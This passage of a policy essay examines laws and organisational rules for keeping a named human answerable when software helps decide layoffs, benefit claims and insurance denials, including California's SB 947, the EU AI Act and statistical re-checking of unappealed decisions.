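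The duty to have a human decide covers only restrictions, suspensions, terminations and decisions that do equivalent harm. Software can still offer journeys and set pay, which are the subject of the Dutch collective claim against Uber. A driver who gradually receives worse journeys would have to argue that the loss was as harmful as a suspension before the duty applied.

These rules are not yet national law for most platform workers in Europe. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement them. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic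 had already adopted parts of the directive.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) warns that the late countries risk fines. Fines don't help an individual driver much, because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A driver whom Uber dismisses in Amsterdam this month still has to rely on the GDPR.

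Several American states impose a similar duty on health insurers. Under California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law applies to software tools generally, so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its system isn't an algorithm.

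SB 1120 is unusually specific about what the reviewer has to look at. A doctor who refuses fifty requests in ten seconds without opening a file clearly breaks it, but one who opens each file for thirty seconds is harder to catch, since the law sets no minimum time and a regulator would need the insurer's logs to see how long each review took. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, but the director's signature on a denial doesn't show whether this happened.

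These state laws also leave many patients out. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. Federal Medicare law overrides state rules too, as the families suing over nH Predict found, though Medicare itself requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. California adopted another law in 2026 that keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*), but that law concerns treatment rather than insurance.

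### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California's first attempt to regulate automated dismissals, SB 7 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying he shared the concerns of its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, but found the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, adds that Newsom thought the bill duplicated existing regulation and might harm businesses. McNerney tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026.

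As enacted, *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers from relying *solely* on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the decision. It must also send the employee a separate written notice that it used the system and that a human reviewed the result. Neither requirement applies to an employer that relies on the system less than that.

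The law doesn't define "primarily", and the employer is the first to judge whether it applies. A human resources director who considered the scores alongside each department's needs might sincerely conclude that she had not relied primarily on the software. The fifty employees would then receive no notice and might never learn that a system had scored them.

The duty to corroborate is also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. Corroborating a result means looking for evidence that supports it, and the firm's ticket log supports the technician's low count.

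CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written shortly before Newsom signed the bill, tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. Employers would do well to follow this advice, but the statute lists these only as examples of what the reviewer may use. The bill's June version, which the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed, went further by requiring an "independent investigation", a phrase missing from the final law.

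If a reviewer does look further and concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the law bars the employer from using it for the decision. A ticket count that leaves out months of training is arguably incomplete. But the law doesn't require her to call the department head to find out about the training.

The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators weakened it in other ways before it passed. They removed workers' right to sue for damages and replaced the right to a copy of their data from the past 12 months with a right to a description of it. They also changed "worker" to "employee" and deleted most references to deactivation, so the law probably doesn't protect drivers whom an app treats as contractors.

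The surviving provision on the burden of proof may matter more than the review itself. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that said people had chosen the names, as Meta did, would need evidence of that.

An employer could argue, however, that this provision doesn't shift the burden of proof in a layoff. It applies once it is established that the system made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and does not mention termination at that point. The wording looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

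The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor would have to bring the case, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the invented firm broke the law once for each of its fifty layoffs, it would owe $25,000, less than 1% of the $3 million it saves in a year. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the possible remedies, so the full cost could be much higher. How seriously employers take the law will probably depend on how often officials enforce it.

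### Trained overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems used for purposes it classes as *high-risk*, but it does not require a person to make the final decision. These include systems that evaluate workers or help decide on dismissals, and systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Organisations that use these systems, called *deployers* in the Act, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. The supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it.

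The Act lists the qualities that overseers need, but it doesn't require deployers to show how many errors their overseers catch. An organisation could meet much of this requirement by sending its overseers on a good training course.

The Act would also miss some of the most harmful failures. It is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably excludes Robodebt's income averaging and Cigna's list of approved tests. For private health insurance, it classifies pricing and risk assessment as high-risk uses, but not refusing claims.

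These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, as MindLounge reports. For AI built into regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028.

### Explanations and second opinions

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, so a deployer cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. Because the right depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, people will probably have to wait until the end of 2027 to use it.

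The GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how. A bare formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

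Under this standard, the firm might have to tell the technician that closing forty more tickets would have saved her job. She could use that to spot a mistake in the count or to argue that the training should have counted, but no one would have to defend the choice of tickets as a measure. SB 947 would give her less. A "meaningful, objective description" of her own data need not include how the system weighed it, so she might learn only her ticket count, which she may well know already.

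A right to review has a similar weakness if the reviewer only reapplies the original standard. The GDPR and the British Act guarantee human intervention but don't require the human to be independent of whoever made the first decision. Nick van Terheyden, for example, won his appeal against Cigna only when it reached an outside reviewer. SB 947 doesn't create a right of appeal. The notice it requires must give the employee a person's contact details, but that person doesn't have to reopen the case.

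None of the six laws clearly requires a human to deliver the news. The lawyers who advised SHRM's readers to involve a human were mainly concerned with other risks. Bradford Newman thought an AI working alone would probably include something in a layoff notice that doesn't belong there or that breaks the rules on such notices. An employer could follow this advice by having a lawyer approve the text before the software sends it.

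### Liability for the outcome

Some laws, often including discrimination law, make an organisation liable for a harmful result whether or not a person made the decision. An American employer may not select people for layoffs because they have a disability or took protected leave, and using software to do it is no defence. An employer is sometimes also liable for a neutral-looking measure that disadvantages one group much more than others and that the job does not justify. CDF Labor Law notes that California's Civil Rights Council has had specific rules on automated systems in employment since October 2025.

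An employer cannot defeat such a claim just by proving that a human signed the list. Liability therefore gives the employer a reason to compare layoff rates before using it. This probably works better than requiring somebody to look at each name, since a bias against people on leave may show up only in the totals.

But this kind of liability covers only certain harms. The technician was not on leave, and in most American states using a foolish measure of performance is not illegal. In Britain, she could claim unfair dismissal if she had worked there long enough, and a tribunal would consider whether the firm had consulted her and used reasonable criteria. But tribunals usually ask whether a reasonable employer could have acted as this one did, rather than rescoring employees themselves, so they might accept a count of closed tickets.

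Claimants also have to prove their case, often without access to the system. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

All these laws place most of the liability on the organisation. The firm may have to pay compensation while the directors who set the savings target never explain it to anyone.

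### Federal attempts to override the states

California's laws may also face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered burdensome. The order cannot override a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

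The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress was considering AI legislation again by May 2026, when KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reviewed patient protections and listed areas to watch. A broad federal override could cancel SB 947 before it takes effect in July 2027.

State laws that don't single out AI, such as the older rules on medical review of claims, would be harder to override with a federal law against state AI regulation. A rule that a doctor must read the patient's file, for example, applies whatever software the insurer uses.

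## Deployment rules that keep a person answerable

A law can require a doctor to read the patient's file, but the insurer decides how many files the doctor gets in a day and how it treats a doctor who refuses to sign. An organisation makes many such choices when it starts using AI for unpleasant decisions. It could adopt these eight rules, each of which targets a failure seen in the experiments or the cases.

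| Rule | Failure it targets | Record that would show compliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A named decider gives the reasons in their own name | Nobody can justify the outcome | Signed reasons, dated before the decision takes effect | Inferred from mixed research on accountability |
| 2. The decider, or someone else who can change the outcome, delivers the news | Objections reach nobody who can act on them | Notes of each meeting and of any change that followed | Mostly inferred |
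| 3. Written criteria replace a bare goal | A vague goal gives cover for misconduct | Criteria dated before the first run, and a log of every run | Tested directly, but with die rolls |
| 4. Reviewers have a caseload limit and get planted test cases | Reviewers approve without checking | Time spent per file, and share of planted errors caught | Test cases validated at an airport; limits inferred |
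| 5. The organisation logs how often reviewers override the system | Reviewers can refuse only on paper | Recommendation, decision and reason for every case | Inferred |
| 6. Someone who can reverse the decision hears appeals, and others re-check random unappealed cases | Wrong decisions stand because nobody appeals | Appeal results, re-check results and the sampling method | Sound statistics; effect on later decisions untested |
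| 7. Staff describe the system as a tool, not a colleague | People shift responsibility to the software | Organisation charts, letters and incident reports | Tested directly; effect found only in a subgroup |
| 8. Recipients learn what the AI did | People don't know what to question | A copy of each notice | A warning about bias tested; a full notice untested |

### When having to explain a decision improves it

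Several of these rules assume that people decide more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that this depends heavily on the circumstances. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also want accuracy, care more about how the decision was made than what it was, know the subject reasonably well and have a legitimate reason to ask.

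Accountability can make thinking worse. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) sets out a model in which people who know what their audience wants to hear say it because that is easiest. In the same model, people who have already committed themselves look for arguments to defend what they did, which psychologists call *bolstering*. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

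A human resources director who knows that the company's directors want fifty names by Friday will probably supply them. If somebody asks her to justify the list a month later, she will probably look for evidence that it was right. She would have more reason to look for mistakes if she learned, before seeing the system's list, that an outside employment lawyer would question her about how she had checked it. Choosing an outsider matters because people may also adapt to their own group's standards. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, found that accountability can lead them to favour what their colleagues approve of over what is most accurate.

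What the person has to explain also matters. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain the outcome made more self-serving choices than those who expected to explain their process. An insurer that questions its reviewers every month about savings might therefore get worse behaviour than one that asks them how they decided.

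In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for US intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers warn that requiring people to explain how they made a decision can become a ritual, in which they may put their effort into looking rigorous. When organizations measure outcomes instead, people manipulate the measure. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that combining accountability for process with accountability for outcomes can offset some of these faults. For refused claims, random re-checks could supply the outcome measure. Layoffs have no obvious equivalent, because nobody finds out how the dismissed employees would have performed.

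There is less evidence on people who work with automation, and it is mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an automated aid. Students with a less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the researchers had made them accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may have been more careful anyway. These results are a weak basis for expecting a required signature to change how an experienced manager works.

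### Giving the reasons and the news

Naming the person who made a decision is useful even if the rule doesn't improve the decision, because the recipient knows whom to question. Writing half a page of reasons for each case might take thirty minutes, but employers may worry more about the legal risk, since a written reason can help someone who sues.

An organisation could evade the rule by naming a junior employee, who would then be in the same position as the nearest human operator Elish describes. It could also let a chatbot write the reasons for the decider to sign. Both evasions are harder if the decider has to answer questions without the written reasons in front of them, and if the record shows that they could have decided otherwise.

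Professional guidance on delivering layoffs mostly concerns tact and legal risk. Mary Kathryn King, a lawyer quoted by SHRM, says that experienced human resources professionals should deliver the news because nothing can replace their judgement, empathy and training. She compares unedited AI text to "a text message breakup" and warns that remaining staff may read it too. SHRM also cites a 2023 study in which layoff announcements damaged a company's brand for two to 48 weeks, depending largely on how the company communicated.

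A kind human resources officer without the authority to change a decision can only promise to pass an objection on, while the department head may be clumsier but can withdraw a name. Having both attend would combine tact with authority, but it would take another person's time and cause the manager some distress. Garofalo's experiment with spokespeople slightly supports involving the person who made the decision. Nobody seems to have tested whether facing the recipient leads managers to correct more mistakes.

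The easiest way around this rule is to make the decision final before the meeting. A manager who formally has the power to change it then reads from a script while the technical staff close the employee's accounts. The organisation could instead keep the decision provisional for, say, five working days after the manager tells the employee. If, according to its notes, none of several hundred meetings changed a decision, the managers probably had no real power to do so.

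### Criteria written before anyone sees a name

The rule on written criteria has some of the strongest experimental support of the eight. In the die-roll study by Köbis and colleagues, far more people stayed honest when they had to write rules for a machine than when they gave it a goal. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a People Managing People article for human resources managers, advises organisations to place any process in which a system chooses its own criteria in the most ambiguous category.

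Written criteria can still shield people from blame if someone writes them to fit the result. An analyst could run six versions of a formula, show the directors six lists and write down the formula behind the list they liked. The organisation should fix the criteria before the system scores anyone, and it should log every run. If it has to change the criteria later, the log should show who asked for the change and which names the change added or removed.

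Agreeing on criteria takes a few hours of senior people's time. It also tempts an organisation to rely on what it can count, so the rule works best with a reviewer or appeal body that can point out what the criteria missed.

### Enough time, and tests that reviewers can't see coming

A reviewer with 1.2 seconds per claim cannot check anything, so caseloads need some limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

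Choosing the limit on reviewers' workload is much harder. The EU lets airport security officers inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per shift, rest periods after emotionally demanding decisions and no other duties during reviews, but gives no numbers. Reviewers can also stay within a limit and still skim, so the organisation needs some way to measure what they catch.

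Real bombs are so rare that an airport security officer's daily work shows almost nothing about whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether the image was a test.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. Planted cases are therefore a reasonable measure of how well people perform the real task, at least at an airport.

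A score based on a few tests is mostly luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per officer gave a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between officers. The tests had to be hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them. A standard formula predicts how reliability rises with more tests:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

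Here *k* is the number of tests in the new set divided by the number in the original set. If a score has consequences for the person, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, it would take about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

The insurer's software proposes 10,000 refusals a month, and a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each case reads 640 of them. If 3% of her cases were planted, about the same share as at the airport, she would see 19 a month. She would need five months to see 100 and about 20 months to see 390. The insurer shouldn't discipline her over one bad month, but it could judge its whole team of sixteen much sooner, because together they would see about 300 planted cases a month. Reading those would add 75 hours of work a month.

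Reviewers might learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), security officers judged that 34% of a sample of test images contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with a weapon in a bag. An insurer could make its tests more realistic by reusing refusals that patients had overturned on appeal, with the names and dates changed. It would have to include correct refusals too, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting every test refusal. It would also need to make sure that no planted refusal reached a patient.

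*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a similar exercise for anyone who uses AI advice, in which the organisation deliberately worsens the AI's output and checks whether people still follow it. Laboratory research suggests that many would. Skitka reports in *Automation* on an experiment for NASA in which students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that was right 94% of the time. They knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Yet when the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it an average of 3.9 times out of 6.

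### What an override log can reveal

An enterprise architect interviewed in a People Managing People article says organisations usually record the final decision but not any disagreement with the system. The article recommends counting how often people overruled the AI in the past six months and finding out what happened next. It argues that a count of zero most likely means either that the system is nearly perfect or that people can't really overrule it.

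That is reasonable when there are many cases but too strong when there are few. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 41% of the errors, would override about 2% of cases. If she overrode none of 10,000 cases, that would be strong evidence that she wasn't checking properly. But there is a 44% chance that she would find nothing to override in 40 cases, even if she checked every file just as well.

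Override rates above zero need a second measure too, such as planted cases. Spanish police use Viogén, a system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence, and follow its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether officers still judge for themselves.

Logging overrides can discourage them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers could overrule it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If only disagreement requires a written reason, agreeing is the safer choice for a busy adviser. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, and making sure that reviewers' careers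 don't suffer when overrides slow them down.

A target for overrides would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by reversing trivial cases. People who are free to override may also not use that freedom for the recipient's benefit. The EDPS describes field experiments with 1,400 professionals in which those working with AI were as likely to follow unfair recommendations as fair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

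Logging takes only a few minutes per case. If the log records frequent interventions by reviewers, the EDPS advises treating this as a sign that the system is faulty and should not be used until someone fixes it.

### Re-checking 100 refusals that nobody appealed

An organisation can evade the appeals part of the sixth rule by appointing a reviewer who only reapplies the original standard. Even a good appeals process misses the cases nobody appeals, so the rule also requires re-checking some of those.

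Suppose an insurer draws 100 unappealed denials at random and has independent doctors read the files. They find that 20 were wrong, so the best estimate for all unappealed denials is 20%. The margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share wrong × (1 − share wrong) ÷ sample size) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08

The true share is therefore likely to be between 12% and 28%. (The 1.96 gives a range that captures the true share in about 95% of samples.)

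The re-check gives a much narrower estimate than appeals data alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 denials, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 8% to 98% based on appeals. The re-check suggests that about 180 of the 900 unappealed denials were wrong, with a range of 108 to 252. Adding the 80 that the insurer reversed on appeal brings the total to about 260, or 26% of all denials, with a range of 19% to 33%.

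If each file takes half an hour, the re-check takes 50 hours. It would take just as long for an insurer with four million denials, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. The EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. That would mean only four files for a small agency with 40 decisions, and 30,000 for Cigna's 300,000 refusals, far more than an overall estimate needs.

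Halving the margin of error to 4 points requires four times as many files. A sample of 100 also provides little information about any one treatment, since it might contain only three or four denials for nursing care, for example. Even if the doctors found no mistakes in the sample, up to about 3% of all the denials could still be wrong.

All of this assumes the doctors are right. If they overlook one wrong denial in five, finding 20 means there were about 25. They may also hesitate to contradict colleagues, so it would help to hide the original decision and mix in some approved requests. The EDPS also recommends including positive and negative outcomes. An insurer could cheat by choosing the files itself or leaving out the expensive ones, so the record has to show how the insurer drew the sample.

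The insurer would owe payment to the 20 patients whose denials were wrong. It would also know that many more of the denials it had not re-checked were probably wrong, and would have to decide whether to look for them.

### What to call the system, and what to tell people about it

Calling the software a tool takes almost no effort, so the rule is worth following even though the evidence for it is thin. A company could take Kevin off the organisation chart and still blame "the system" whenever something goes wrong, so incident reports are a better test of compliance than job titles. Each report should name the people who chose the system, set its criteria and approved the result. The EDPS checklist also calls for an investigation of the underlying causes after a failure, so that blame doesn't fall only on the last person who handled the case.

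A notice to recipients, by contrast, is meant to keep them from accepting a decision just because a machine made it. A reminder about AI bias had this effect in Chao and Choi's experiments. For the support technician, a useful notice might read: "Software ranked support staff by tickets closed. It had no information about other work you did. I reviewed the ranking and decided to end your job." Her department head would sign it and explain how to appeal.

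Organisations can comply with a notice rule in form only, using a sentence such as "we use technology to support our decisions". Chao and Choi warn that platitudes give people false confidence and that technical explanations may confuse them. Clear explanations can also mislead. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression with the help of machine recommendations. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Recipients may be just as easily persuaded, so the notice should cover what the system left out as well as what it counted. An employer could test its notices by asking a few recipients what they think the AI did.

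The main cost is that more people may appeal, though an organisation that wants to find its mistakes should welcome that.

### The fifty jobs again

Suppose the firm of 1,000 people repeats its layoff under these rules. The directors sign for the number of jobs to cut and the criteria, and each of the twenty department heads signs for the names in their own department. A head can remove a name without supplying another, and the directors then decide whether to accept a smaller cut. The times in this table are assumptions.

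| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the criteria | 5 people, 4 hours each | 20 |
| Reviewing the fifty names and the fifty who narrowly escaped | 100 files, 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Logging recommendations and decisions | 100 entries, 3 minutes each | 5 |
| Writing reasons and notices | 50 people, 30 minutes each | 25 |
| Telling people in person | 50 meetings, 2 managers, 1 hour each with preparation | 100 |
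| Hearing appeals | 15 appeals, 4 hours each | 60 |
| Re-checking the layoffs nobody appealed | 35 cases, 3 hours each | 105 |
| **Total** | | **365** |

That is a little over seven hours for each person who loses a job. At $60 an hour, the total cost is about $22,000, or less than 1% of the $3 million the firm saves in a year. Spending that much time on a $350 blood test would be much harder to afford.

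The firm re-checks all 35 unappealed layoffs because a sample of ten would reveal very little. It leaves out the planted test cases because a department head would spot an invented employee at once, and two or three names are too few to measure a reviewer's skill.

The technician now has several chances to keep her job. The people writing the criteria might think of training, and her department head would probably remember it when he read her file. If he forgot, she could tell him at the meeting, while he could still withdraw her name, or raise it on appeal. She might also ask why the firm had not frozen hiring instead. Her department head couldn't answer that, so her notice would need to include the directors' names and their reasons for cutting fifty jobs.
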